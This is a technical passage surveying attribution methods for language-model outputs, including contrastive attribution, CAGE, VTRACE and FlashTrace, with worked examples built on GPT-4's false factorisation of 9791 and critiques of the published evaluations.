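The compounding argument also assumes that a model predicts the next token well whenever the preceding text is correct. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes errors that accumulate during generation from a failure to learn accurate next-token prediction during training. If errors only accumulate during generation, a program that detects an error and backtracks may rescue the answer, but this won't help if the model never learned to make the right choice.

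The second problem can arise from teacher forcing, the usual training method, which shows the model the correct earlier tokens at every step. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrate it with a graph in which several paths lead out from a central node, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal. After the first step, each node has only one way forward, so the model can find the next node in the list of connections without planning. Choosing the first step requires working out which path reaches the goal, but the shortcut leaves too little training signal for the model to learn this. When the model later writes a path by itself, it can choose the wrong first step and then follow that path correctly to the wrong end.

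Both the transformer and Mamba, a different architecture, failed at this task on new graphs of the kind they had trained on. Training them to predict several tokens at once helped in some settings.

An attribution method would probably give similar scores in both situations, assigning most of the credit for each later node to the node before it. A developer couldn't tell from the scores whether to add a checking step or change the training.

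The primality errors share features with each kind of failure. GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" for three quarters of the primes, so the error was frequent. But it could reject most of its false factors afterwards, so a program that checked the factors and backtracked might still have helped.

### An attribution table for the false factors

GPT-4's answer was "No, 9791 is not a prime number. It can be factored into 13 × 751." The table below uses invented numbers to show what the answer's attribution scores might look like. Each score is the fall in a token's log-probability when one earlier word is removed and the rest of the text stays fixed. The table leaves out some words and treats each number as one token.

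| Predicted token | Is | 9791 | prime | No | Other generated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | | |
| 9791 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| not | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| prime | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| factored | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 13 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 751 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

In the top row, which describes the mistake, "Is" has the highest score because it makes the text a yes-or-no question, so a one-word answer becomes more likely. In the next row, "9791" has a high score because the model copies the number from the question, which is a harmless step. "No" then makes "not" likely, and the two words together make "factored" more likely.

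In the last two rows, 70% of the credit goes to words the model wrote. "No" gets only 0.7 of it directly, because "not" and "factored" now carry much of its influence. The prompt still contributes, since plausible factors have to suit the size of the number, but that only explains which factors the model wrote, not why it was listing factors at all.

Combining the three prompt columns gives the following scores:

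| Rule | Is | 9791 | prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.6 | **4.4** | 2.3 |
| Mean | 0.23 | **0.63** | 0.33 |
| Maximum | 1.5 | **2.5** | 1.2 |
| Row for "No" alone | **1.5** | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The sum correctly ranks "9791" first, as the word on which this exact text depended most. It ranks "Is" last because that word had the largest effect on the wrong answer, "No", but little effect on the rest of the text. The mean gives the same ranking. The maximum also ranks "9791" first, but only because the model repeated the number. All three rules therefore give the highest score to the word that contributed least to "No".

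A longer justification would make this worse. Suppose the model made the same mistake but wrote 30 more tokens about the false factors, each adding 0.1 to the attribution for "9791". The sum for "9791" would rise to 7.4, the mean would fall to 0.20 and the maximum would stay at 2.5. Explaining only the false factors wouldn't help either, because "9791" would get 1.3, "prime" 0.1 and "Is" 0.

These conclusions about attribution are inferences. Zhang and colleagues showed that models make false claims they can separately reject, but they had no access to the probabilities of ChatGPT or GPT-4 and computed no attribution scores. Chakrabarti found that false claims tend to come in runs, but did not measure which words received credit for them. Earlier measurements on other models show that generated text can receive a large share of the credit. None of these studies tested whether summing the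 scores of a snowballed answer hides the prompt words that led to its first mistake. That prediction follows from how the rules work, and the size of the effect in real answers is unknown.

### Explaining the first wrong token

A direct remedy is to set the justification aside and explain the token where the answer went wrong. The explanation becomes more specific if it compares that token with a correct alternative. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested this approach on benchmark failures by explaining the difference between two logits:

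$$\Delta \ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{correct alternative})$$

AttnLRP divided this difference among the earlier tokens. Tokens with positive scores favoured the error, and those with negative scores favoured the alternative.

For the prime number, the comparison would be between "No" and "Yes". Suppose "Is" adds 2.0 to both logits, "9791" adds 0.4 to both, and "prime" adds 0.9 to "No" but only 0.3 to "Yes". The contrastive scores are then 0 for "Is" and "9791" and 0.6 for "prime". "Is" explains why the model gave a one-word answer, but not why it chose the wrong word. If "prime" really had this effect, the model might have learned to associate such questions with "No" because most numbers aren't prime.

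Most of the effort goes into finding the two tokens. Tan and colleagues defined the wrong token as the earliest one that departs from a correct course, and had four language models propose it independently. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases, but agreed exactly in only 56% to 74%. Human annotators then checked the proposals.

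For the alternative, the researchers looked through the model's ten most likely tokens at that position and took the highest-ranked one that would lead to a better continuation. If none did, they tried a larger model's top ten and finally chose a token by hand. They kept a pair only if replacing the wrong token put the answer back on course and the two logits differed by more than 1. Most failures did not pass these filters:

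| Benchmark | Type of task | Failures collected | Usable | No suitable alternative found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step work with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

Requiring the answer to recover goes beyond attribution because it tests whether changing one token changes what follows. In most of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers found no token that passed this test. Some of these failures may not have depended on a single token. In others, the model may have been too weak to finish correctly even from a good start, since the models tested had only 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

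The researchers who inspected the usable failures judged that the input scores alone were enough to explain most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common pattern was too little credit for a relevant word. In one case, the prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. The word "commas" in the prompt had not counted against the error, whereas it did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

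The method did worst on MATH, where many errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers. For instance, the model calculated $1.0175^{20}$ as 1.40 instead of 1.41. Knowing which words made "0" more likely than "1" does little to explain why the calculation failed. In another case, the method assigned most of the credit to the marker at the start of the text and very little to the reasoning.

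Primality could be difficult for the same reason. If GPT-4 can't test a number for factors before writing its first word, contrastive scores may show a bias towards "No", but the missing calculation may not be caused by any word in the prompt.

Judging when a failure counts as explained is also partly subjective. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards they agreed on 88% of 34 programming cases. A masking test gives more objective support. In all 60 failures tested, hiding the highest-scoring input tokens changed the model's top prediction from the wrong token to a different one, and an average of 1.7 tokens had to be hidden. Ranking the tokens by plain gradients instead worked in 96.7% of cases and required hiding an average of 3.7 tokens. The new prediction didn't have to be correct, and the test didn't cover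 the rest of the answer.

Tan and colleagues switched off thinking mode for every benchmark except GAIA2, because errors are harder to trace when the model goes back and revises its reasoning. When they switched it on for 21 IFEval failures, the pair of tokens to compare changed in four of them, and one answer never ended. They leave errors that build up over several steps to future work, and suggest contrasting whole phrases or reasoning steps when no single token is responsible for the error.

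## CAGE and VTRACE: adding up influence along every path

Tan and colleagues had to locate the first wrong token before they could explain it, and most failures had no usable pair of tokens to compare. Another approach can start from any token in the answer, such as a false factor, and trace the credit assigned to the model's own words back to the prompt. CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which Walker and Ewetz published in December 2025, does this by adding up the influence along every path from an output token to the prompt. VTRACE, from September 2026, does something similar for models that process images as well as text.

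### A walk back to the prompt

CAGE starts with the attribution table from any base method. The usual procedure, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, drops the triangular block for generated tokens and adds up the remaining scores. CAGE keeps the block. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for generated token $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is its share of the positive credit. Take two prompt tokens and three generated tokens with these shares:

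| Predicted token | p1 | p2 | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| g2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| g3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The direct scores for g3 assign all of the prompt's credit to p2. But g3 depends mostly on g2, g2 depends mostly on g1, and the model wrote g1 mainly because of p1.

To include this influence, imagine a random walk that starts at g3 and uses the shares as probabilities. It moves to g2 with probability 0.6, to p2 with probability 0.3 and to g1 with probability 0.1. From a generated token it moves again, and at a prompt token it stops. Every step goes to an earlier token, so the walk always ends in the prompt. The total influence of a prompt token is the probability that the walk ends there:

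| Path from g3 | Ending at p1 | Ending at p2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0.300 |
| Through g1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 |
| Through g2 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.060 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.060 |
| Through g2, then g1 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.048 |
| **Total** | **0.582** | **0.418** |

So p1 goes from no credit to more than half.

The number of possible paths doubles with each extra generated token, which makes listing them hopeless for a real answer. Matrix multiplication does the same work. If we add a row of zeros for each prompt token to make $A$ square, then $A^2$ contains the weights of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

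$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because no walk can take more steps than there are generated tokens.

The paper also gives a step-by-step formula for a single token $\tau$, which needs some care:

$$a^{\tau} = A_{\tau,:} + \sum_{i=\tau-1}^{1} A_{\tau,i}\, A_{i,:}$$

With the original shares as coefficients, this counts only paths that pass through at most one generated token. It gives p1 a score of 0.15 and p2 a score of 0.37, so p2 still ranks higher, but the scores sum to 0.52 instead of 1. To get the right answer, a program has to update the coefficients during the pass. After it distributes g2's 0.6, the coefficient for g1 becomes 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and the program distributes that amount next.

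To explain several tokens at once, CAGE adds up their rows of $Y$. Each row sums to 1, so every selected token has equal weight. Walker and Ewetz criticise row attribution for assuming that all intermediate tokens contribute equally, but CAGE still weights the tokens it explains equally.

Summing influence along every path changes the attributions for GPT-4's false factors. The last column of the earlier table pooled the credit for several generated words, so suppose that in each row all of this credit goes to one word. It goes to "13" in the row for "751", to "factored" in the row for "13", to "not" in the rows for "factored" and the generated "prime", and to the copied "9791" in the row for "not".

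| What is scored | Is | 9791 | prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| "751", direct scores | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| "751", all paths | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Whole answer, sum of direct scores | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Whole answer, all paths | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The word "Is" has the largest effect on the mistaken "No", and it moves from last place to first for the whole answer. Normalising the rows without following the paths would leave it last, with 0.7 against 1.7 for "9791", so the change comes from the indirect credit. But the lead is narrow, the numbers are invented, and Walker and Ewetz did not test CAGE on answers with a known early mistake.

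### How CAGE did in tests

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They built both from the same five base methods:

- ablation, which replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence markers and measures the fall in log-probability
- context length probing, which makes the same replacement but measures the KL divergence
- ReAGent, which fills the gap with text predicted by another language model
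- Integrated Gradients with 20 steps
- Integrated Gradients multiplied by attention weights

They scored sentences instead of tokens. An output of one sentence would have been useless for the comparison, since it has no earlier generated sentences for credit to pass through, so they chose three datasets with longer outputs:

| Dataset | Prompt | Text to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Nine Wikipedia claims and an instruction to list three of them | Two of the claims in a prepared list of three |
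| Math | A school arithmetic question with "Unrelated sentence." inserted among its sentences | The final sentence of the model's solution |
| MorehopQA | A long passage and a question that takes several steps | The model's answer |

In one MorehopQA question, the model has to find the director of a 2004 film and count the letters between the first and last letters of her first name. Her name is "Martha", so the answer is four, the number of letters in "arth".

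On Math, the researchers measured attribution coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that receive a roughly equal share of the credit. A sentence counts as covered if its share of the total lies between $\frac{1}{2n}$ and $\frac{3}{2n}$, where $n$ is the number of relevant sentences. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. The largest relative gain was with ReAGent on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where coverage rose from 0.196 to 0.458. Coverage fell slightly in the other three comparisons. With Integrated Gradients, it fell from 0.160 to 0.151 on the larger Llama model and from 0.582 to 0.580 on the larger Qwen model. With attention weights included, it fell from 0.406 to 0.399 on the larger Qwen model.

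These wins are weaker evidence than they look, because the coverage measure favors evenly spread credit. In the published example, every other sentence is a distractor. Suppose a question has three relevant sentences and two distractors. A method that credits all five equally gives each 20%, which is inside the accepted range of 17% to 50%, so it gets perfect coverage without distinguishing relevant sentences from distractors. Equal credit gives perfect coverage whenever there are no more distractors than relevant sentences, while the best average in the paper is 0.635. Path sums tend to spread credit more widely than direct scores, so some of the improvement in coverage could come from the spreading alone.

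Deletion tests don't have this problem, since a flat score gives no useful order for removing sentences. CAGE won all 80 comparisons in the main tables. Half used the area under the deletion curve, and half used a variant (MAS) that also penalises scores whose sizes don't match the fall in probability. The average improvement was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. CAGE won another 40 comparisons in the appendix with the smaller models. The wins ranged from substantial to negligible. The area fell from 0.305 to 0.230 for ablation on MorehopQA with the larger Qwen model, but only from 0.185 to 0.184 for context length probing on Facts, where the standard deviation across 500 examples was 0.10.

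It is less clear why CAGE wins. When the base method is ablation, a deletion test that tracked only the explained text would favour the direct scores, at least for the first sentence it removes. This is because the influence CAGE adds runs through earlier generated sentences, which don't change during the test.

One possible explanation is that the test tracks the whole generation, including the reasoning before the final sentence, though the paper describes the quantity only as the probability of the original output. In that case, path sums would have an advantage because they credit prompt sentences that mattered for the reasoning. But a simple sum of direct scores over the whole generation would also credit those sentences, so it would be the fairer comparison. Another possible explanation is that removing several sentences together has very different effects from removing each one alone.

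The individual examples are similarly inconclusive. In one from Facts, CAGE gave credit to a claim that the list had already used, which Walker and Ewetz interpret as the model keeping track of its earlier items to avoid repeating them. But CAGE passes credit back to that claim whenever the list's first item receives any credit, whatever the reason.

### VTRACE: many weak paths from an image

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, a method for models that answer questions about images. Such a model splits the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. When it writes out its reasoning before answering, the last words depend mostly on the words just before them, and the patches get hardly any direct credit.

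For each pair of tokens, VTRACE measures how much the earlier token contributes to the attention update at the later token's position, averaged over the layers. It first subtracts the average contribution of all image patches or all text tokens, so that the score reflects what is particular to the token. As in CAGE, negative values become zero. VTRACE then divides the entire table $W$ by its largest entry to get $\hat{W}$ and sums the paths:

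$$R = \gamma \hat{W} + \gamma^2 \hat{W}^2 + \gamma^3 \hat{W}^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma \hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

For $\gamma = 1$, the right-hand side equals $\hat{W}(I - \hat{W})^{-1}$, which has the same form as CAGE's formula. The methods differ mainly in their weights, since CAGE rescales each row separately and VTRACE divides all entries by the same number.

The decay rate $\gamma$ controls how fast a path's weight shrinks with its length, and it can change the ranking. In the small example, after dividing the shares by the largest share, 0.9, p1 scores 0.78 and p2 scores 0.49 with $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, they score 0.12 and 0.20. The order reverses because most of p1's credit comes from a three-step path, which is cut to an eighth, while p2's direct credit is only halved.

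Yuan and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma = 1$ and use it by default. The product of weights along a path then shrinks only because most entries are well below the largest one. Since the rows no longer sum to 1, the total over all paths has no fixed limit. If every pair of tokens had a weight of 0.1, the total between two tokens with $m$ others in between would be $0.1 \times 1.1^m$, which is about 1,400 for $m = 100$. Real tables are much sparser, but long responses could still inflate the scores of early tokens.

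Two further steps turn $R$ into a ranking. First, a token's score counts the paths that pass through it as well as those that begin there, which raises the score of an input token that receives information from earlier inputs. VTRACE then rescales the image scores as a group. It masks the image, the text, and both, measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time, and sets the image's share of the total with a two-player Shapley calculation.

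The method's motivating example is an officer's cap in a photograph. Direct scores ranked the patch with the cap 164th out of 176. Following only the path with the highest attribution moved it to 51st, and summing all paths moved it to 2nd. The influence ran through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge", and no single path carried much of it. In a broader measurement, the image's share of the answer's credit also rose as longer paths were included, from 0.7% with direct scores to 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths.

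Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six visual reasoning benchmarks against seven other methods, including FlashTrace, which the next section covers. Averages for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with the best rival on each benchmark, were:

| What the test removes or restores | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches only | 6.8% higher | 9.3% lower |
| Image patches and question words | 7.1% higher | 18.0% lower |

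VTRACE also outperformed the other methods in nearly every test on three other models. But on InternVL3.5-8B, it did slightly worse than a method that multiplies attention weights across layers in one insertion test (0.617 against 0.622) and slightly worse than FlashTrace in one deletion test (0.103 against 0.101). Its advantage held for both right and wrong answers. When the test removed both image patches and question words, VTRACE's deletion area was 0.171 for right answers and 0.176 for wrong ones, compared with 0.209 and 0.200 for the best competing methods.

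The path sum accounts for most of this. Without it, the insertion area for image and text together fell from 0.610 to 0.470, and the deletion area rose from 0.187 to 0.273. Removing either of the other two components changed these figures by at most 0.013.

This can happen even though the tests keep the generated response fixed. Removing the cap can't change the word "badge", but it can change the model's internal representation at that word's position, which later words draw on. VTRACE's direct scores cover one attention step at a time, while summing paths also captures routes through several layers and positions. The path sums therefore better describe how information moves through the network when the text is given. They don't necessarily explain why the model chose the word "badge", because a word's scores describe the update at its own position, where the model has already read it.

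CAGE with ablation scores differs in this respect because running the full model with one sentence removed already includes every internal route. Summing paths therefore adds only the influence that would have to pass through different words.

### Lost signs and fixed proportions

Both methods discard negative scores, so they can credit part of a prompt with supporting a word it actually made less likely. In Miglani and colleagues' example, all five parts of the prompt about Dave made "hiking" less likely, "Palm Coast" most of all. After clipping, the prompt has no direct credit for this word. Suppose all the credit for "hiking" goes to "golfing", which comes earlier in the list, and the credit for "golfing" goes back to the prompt. "Palm Coast" accounts for 1.08 of the 3.14 points for "golfing", so it would receive 34% of the credit for "hiking". If no positive score remained anywhere in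 the row, CAGE's formula would divide by zero.

Walker and Ewetz agree that negative scores can contain valuable information, but they clip these scores because signed scores multiplied along long paths change sign repeatedly, cancel each other out and can grow without limit. They also point out that some established methods, such as forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, suppress negative signals too. In their appendix, they test the effect of clipping on 100 MorehopQA inputs with Qwen 3. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

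| Base method and model size | Row attribution | CAGE | Without row normalisation | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, 8 billion | 0.241 | **0.186** | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Ablation, 14 billion | 0.179 | **0.139** | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients, 8 billion | 0.364 | 0.351 | **0.346** | 0.354 |

They conclude that relaxing either constraint consistently makes the results worse. This is true for ablation, where the version without row normalisation did worse than even row attribution on the larger model. Ablation scores can be well above 1, so their product grows quickly along a path. Ten steps with a weight of 2 multiply to 1,024. But with attention and Integrated Gradients, removing row normalisation slightly improved the results. For ablation without normalisation, using raw instead of clipped scores made little difference, so the evidence for normalising is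 clearer than the evidence for clipping.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the signs. Their method, AttriCoT, removes steps of a written line of reasoning, usually one at a time, and fits a linear equation for the log-probability of each later step:

$$\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

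Each indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if its prompt part or earlier step is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may be negative. The constant $\gamma_t$ is unrelated to VTRACE's decay rate. The result is a signed table of how each step affects each later one.

The equations also show why multiplying such scores along a path is problematic. In an ordinary linear system, each equation's output is an input to the next, so summing these products over all paths gives the exact total effect. Here each equation gives the log-probability of a step, but the next equation takes as input only whether that step is present. Lowering the log-probability of "1990" has no effect on "34" unless the model then writes a different year.

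Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence and say it isn't meant to reproduce the full nonlinearity of a transformer. They defend linear propagation by pointing to other methods that also simplify, including linear surrogates and Integrated Gradients. These examples show that the assumption is common, but they don't establish how much error it causes in CAGE.

One source of error is that a word's credit is divided among earlier tokens in the same proportions, whichever later word the credit came from. In the translation example, "chien" gets its meaning from "dog" and its language from the instruction to translate into French. The choice of "est" over "is" depends on the language and hardly at all on the animal. But a walk that reaches "chien" from "est" continues to "dog" just as often as one that came from a word for which the animal mattered. Recording separate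 proportions for each later word would require scoring combinations of tokens, which would take far more runs.

### Words that the prompt does not explain

Row normalisation causes a separate problem, because it assigns all of a token's credit to other tokens even when they barely influenced it. Suppose a model is writing a story and gives "rain" and "snow" a probability of 0.5 each, almost regardless of the prompt. The model randomly samples "snow", and the next ten sentences involve sledges and gloves. The base method might assign "snow" scores of 0.02 for one prompt word and 0.01 for another. Normalisation turns these into 67% and 33%, so all the credit that later words pass to "snow" goes to those two words. This makes the two words look like strong influences on the story, even though "snow" was chosen over "rain" at random.

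The same applies to invented facts. The number 751 doesn't appear in the question about 9791, and GPT-4 probably produced it through a failed calculation or a habit learned in training. CAGE still divides the full credit for "751" among "Is", "9791" and "prime", because its walk has to end in the prompt. For a hallucination, it might be more useful to know that little in the prompt accounts for the word, but a table whose rows all sum to 1 can't show that.

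Normalisation also hides how strongly a source affected an early word. In the earlier example about a man's age, removing one source lowered the probability of "1990" from 0.9 to 0.1, while removing another lowered it only to 0.6. If either were the only source for the year, it would receive all of the credit for "1990" and nearly all of the credit for "34". Yet removing the first source lowers the probability of the right age by 72 percentage points, and removing the second lowers it by 28. CAGE does improve on the plain sum for the source that affected only the opening word. The age hardly depends on that word, so little credit for the age passes through it to that source.

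A program could add a column for credit that no token explains and let some walks end there. Deciding how much credit to put in that column would be difficult, because a low score can mean that the model's training determined the word, that the sampler did, or that the base method missed an influence. VTRACE doesn't normalise rows, so the scores in a row don't have to add up to a fixed total. But its scores measure contributions to attention updates, so a randomly drawn word can have scores as large as those of a word that the prompt made inevitable.

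### Tests that hold the answer fixed

The deletion tests for CAGE and the deletion and insertion tests for VTRACE rescore text that already exists. Yuan and colleagues freeze each response, up to 2,048 tokens long, and measure its average log-probability as they blur patches of the image or replace words in the question with padding. The comparison is fair because every method explains the same text. The tests measure direct effects, since the earlier text of the response stays fixed.

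When CAGE credits a source for "34" through "1990", the credit implies that the source mattered because it led to the year. In the age example, removing that source from the prompt while "1990" stays in the text lowers the log-probability of "34" by only 0.01. A deletion test on the age would therefore count the indirect credit as a mistake, even though the credit correctly identifies where the age came from. A test on the whole response would show a large drop, but almost all of it would come from "1990" itself. Neither test would confirm that the model would have given a different age without the source.

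Holding the text fixed is still reasonable for some purposes. Wei and colleagues separate effects within one piece of reasoning, which they call local, from effects on the range of reasoning a model might have produced. Measuring local effects requires only forward passes and suits a user who wants to understand the text on the screen. But a developer can't use local effects to determine whether fixing a passage in the prompt would have prevented an error.

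A related method comes with a test that does let the answer change. FlowTracer, from Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, also sums paths between the question and the answer, using attention weights. It rescales the influence leaving each token instead of the influence arriving at it, and keeps only paths that reach the answer. The researchers then blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems and had Qwen3-4B-Base generate again:

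| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The ranking clearly predicted which tokens mattered for the outcome. But many of the high-flow tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols, so the test is better evidence of where the model gathers information than of which statements it relied on. Blocking attention is also a severe intervention, since even random blocking changed almost a third of the answers. Neither CAGE nor VTRACE has a published test of this kind.

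*LIFT* (2025) takes a middle course for written reasoning. It replaces one step, lets the model write new steps after it, and measures how much less likely the original answer $a$ to the question $q$ has become:

$$s = \log \frac{p(a \mid q, \text{old reasoning})}{p(a \mid q, \text{new reasoning})}$$

A score of 2 means the new reasoning makes the original answer about seven times less likely. The score includes the influence of the steps in between because they can change, and keeping the answer fixed gives the experimenter one number to compare. Applying the same procedure to the prompt sentences that CAGE ranks highest would test the credit it gives for indirect influence much more directly than deletion does.

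*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes sentences from the input, generates new text, and uses a separate model to judge whether the new text still implies the original sentence. For every attribution method it compared, there was a limit to how much removing the highest-ranked sentences could change the output, because the model can write plausible text from memory. If the answer doesn't change after a deletion, the attribution may be wrong, or the model may have used the passage the first time and not needed it the second time.

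## FlashTrace and Tokengeist: tracing an answer back step by step

CAGE needs a row of scores for every generated token before it can add up any paths, which takes too long for an answer of several thousand tokens. FlashTrace, introduced in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), avoids building the full table by treating the answer as a single target. It scores the model's reasoning and the prompt, then makes the reasoning, weighted by those scores, the next target. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) applies the same idea to conversations, tracing a claim back one turn at a time.

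### Why long reasoning is hard to explain

Pan and colleagues used one question to examine how written reasoning affects attribution. In the question, a value passes from variable to variable through statements scattered over a text. Qwen3-8B answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. When it reasoned first, the reasoning received most of the attribution for the answer, and its share rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. The relevant statements also became harder to find, as the 10% of prompt tokens with the highest attribution included 26% of the relevant tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned.

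Pan and colleagues call this absorption, because the reasoning receives credit that might otherwise go to the prompt. One example can't show how strong the effect usually is, though this one is consistent with the large prefix shares Nguyen found in short answers.

One remedy is to explain the answer first and then each reasoning token that mattered to it. This is slow with most methods because they explain one token at a time. With $M$ tokens to explain and $N$ tokens of context, the program has to score $M \times N$ pairs, each involving vectors with thousands of entries. Pan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours for one output of 5,000 tokens.

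### Scoring a whole span in one pass

FlashTrace builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), which measures how much each source contributes to the vector that represents a token inside the network. If $y$ is that vector and $z$ is the part that came from one source, the score is

$$\text{prox}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\big)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The score is the amount by which the vector would shrink without the source. For $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, the size falls from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. For $z = (-2, 0)$, removing the source would make the vector larger, so the score is 0. Pan and colleagues note that this measures how much information a source contributes, which differs from its causal effect on the output.

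IFR scores each target token separately. FlashTrace first adds up the vectors of all the tokens in the target span $S$, and does the same for the contributions of each source $j$:

$$Y_S = \sum_{i \in S} y_i \qquad\qquad Z_{j \to S} = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from target token $i$ to source $j$, and $v_j$ is the vector that the attention head passes on from the source. Because $v_j$ is the same for every target token, the program can add the attention weights before multiplying by $v_j$. If three answer tokens attend to a source with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the program multiplies $v_j$ by 0.6 and compares the result once with $Y_S$, instead of making three comparisons with separate tokens.

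If the vectors have $D$ entries, the work in each layer falls from about $M \times N \times D$ operations to $N \times (M + D)$. For 5,000 target tokens and 4,096 entries, that is about 2,250 times fewer operations. The program still adds up $M \times N$ attention weights, but these are single numbers rather than vectors.

Adding the vectors before scoring them can lose information. Suppose a source contributes (2, 0) to each of two tokens whose vectors are (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Scoring the tokens separately gives the source 2 for the first and 0 for the second. Adding the vectors first gives (0, 2), and the source then gets 0 for the pair. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such cancellation can happen, but they saw no sign that it harmed their results.

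### From the answer to the reasoning to the prompt

The full algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the model once over the prompt, reasoning and answer, and store its internal vectors and attention weights.
2. Score every token for the answer span, with equal weight on each answer token. Call these scores $w^{(0)}$.
3. Use the scores of the reasoning tokens $T$ as weights for a new target, $Y^{(1)} = \sum_{j \in T} w_j^{(0)} y_j$.
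4. Score every token for this target to get $w^{(1)}$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for as many hops as desired, then combine the prompt scores from all the hops.

Each hop counts only for the share of credit that was still on the reasoning when it began. If $\rho_k$ is the share on the reasoning after hop $k$, the final prompt scores after $K$ hops are

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{prompt}}^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \rho_j\Big)\, w_{\text{prompt}}^{(k)}$$

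The small example from the CAGE section, with prompt tokens p1 and p2, shows what a limited number of hops leaves out. Here we treat g1 and g2 as the reasoning and g3 as the answer. We also assume that a weighted span's scores are the weighted averages of its tokens' scores, which is only roughly true of FlashTrace.

| Hops | p1 | p2 | Credit still on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
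| 1 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 |

After two hops, the scores match the sum over all paths. After one hop, p2 still ranks first, and nearly half of the credit hasn't reached the prompt. Pan and colleagues use one hop in their main experiments.

The result also depends on which text is labelled as reasoning, because credit passes back only through reasoning tokens. GPT-4's answer about 9791 had no separate reasoning section. If a user labelled the whole answer as the target, FlashTrace would discard the credit passed from "751" to "No" and "factored". To trace that credit, the user would have to label the earlier words as reasoning, which means deciding in advance where the influential part ends.

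### How FlashTrace did in tests

RULER is a set of artificial tasks that hide relevant statements in irrelevant text. Because it is known which prompt tokens matter, Pan and colleagues measured the recovery rate, the fraction of those tokens that appear in the top-scoring 10% of the prompt. They used 1,024-token prompts and explained correct answers by Qwen3-8B.

| Task | FlashTrace | Best other method |
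|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the values for 2 keys | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| Retrieve the values for 8 keys | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Follow a variable through 4 links | 75.5% | 25.3% |
| Follow a variable through 10 links | 51.4% | 17.3% |
| Questions that combine documents (HotpotQA) | 38.4% | 33.5% |

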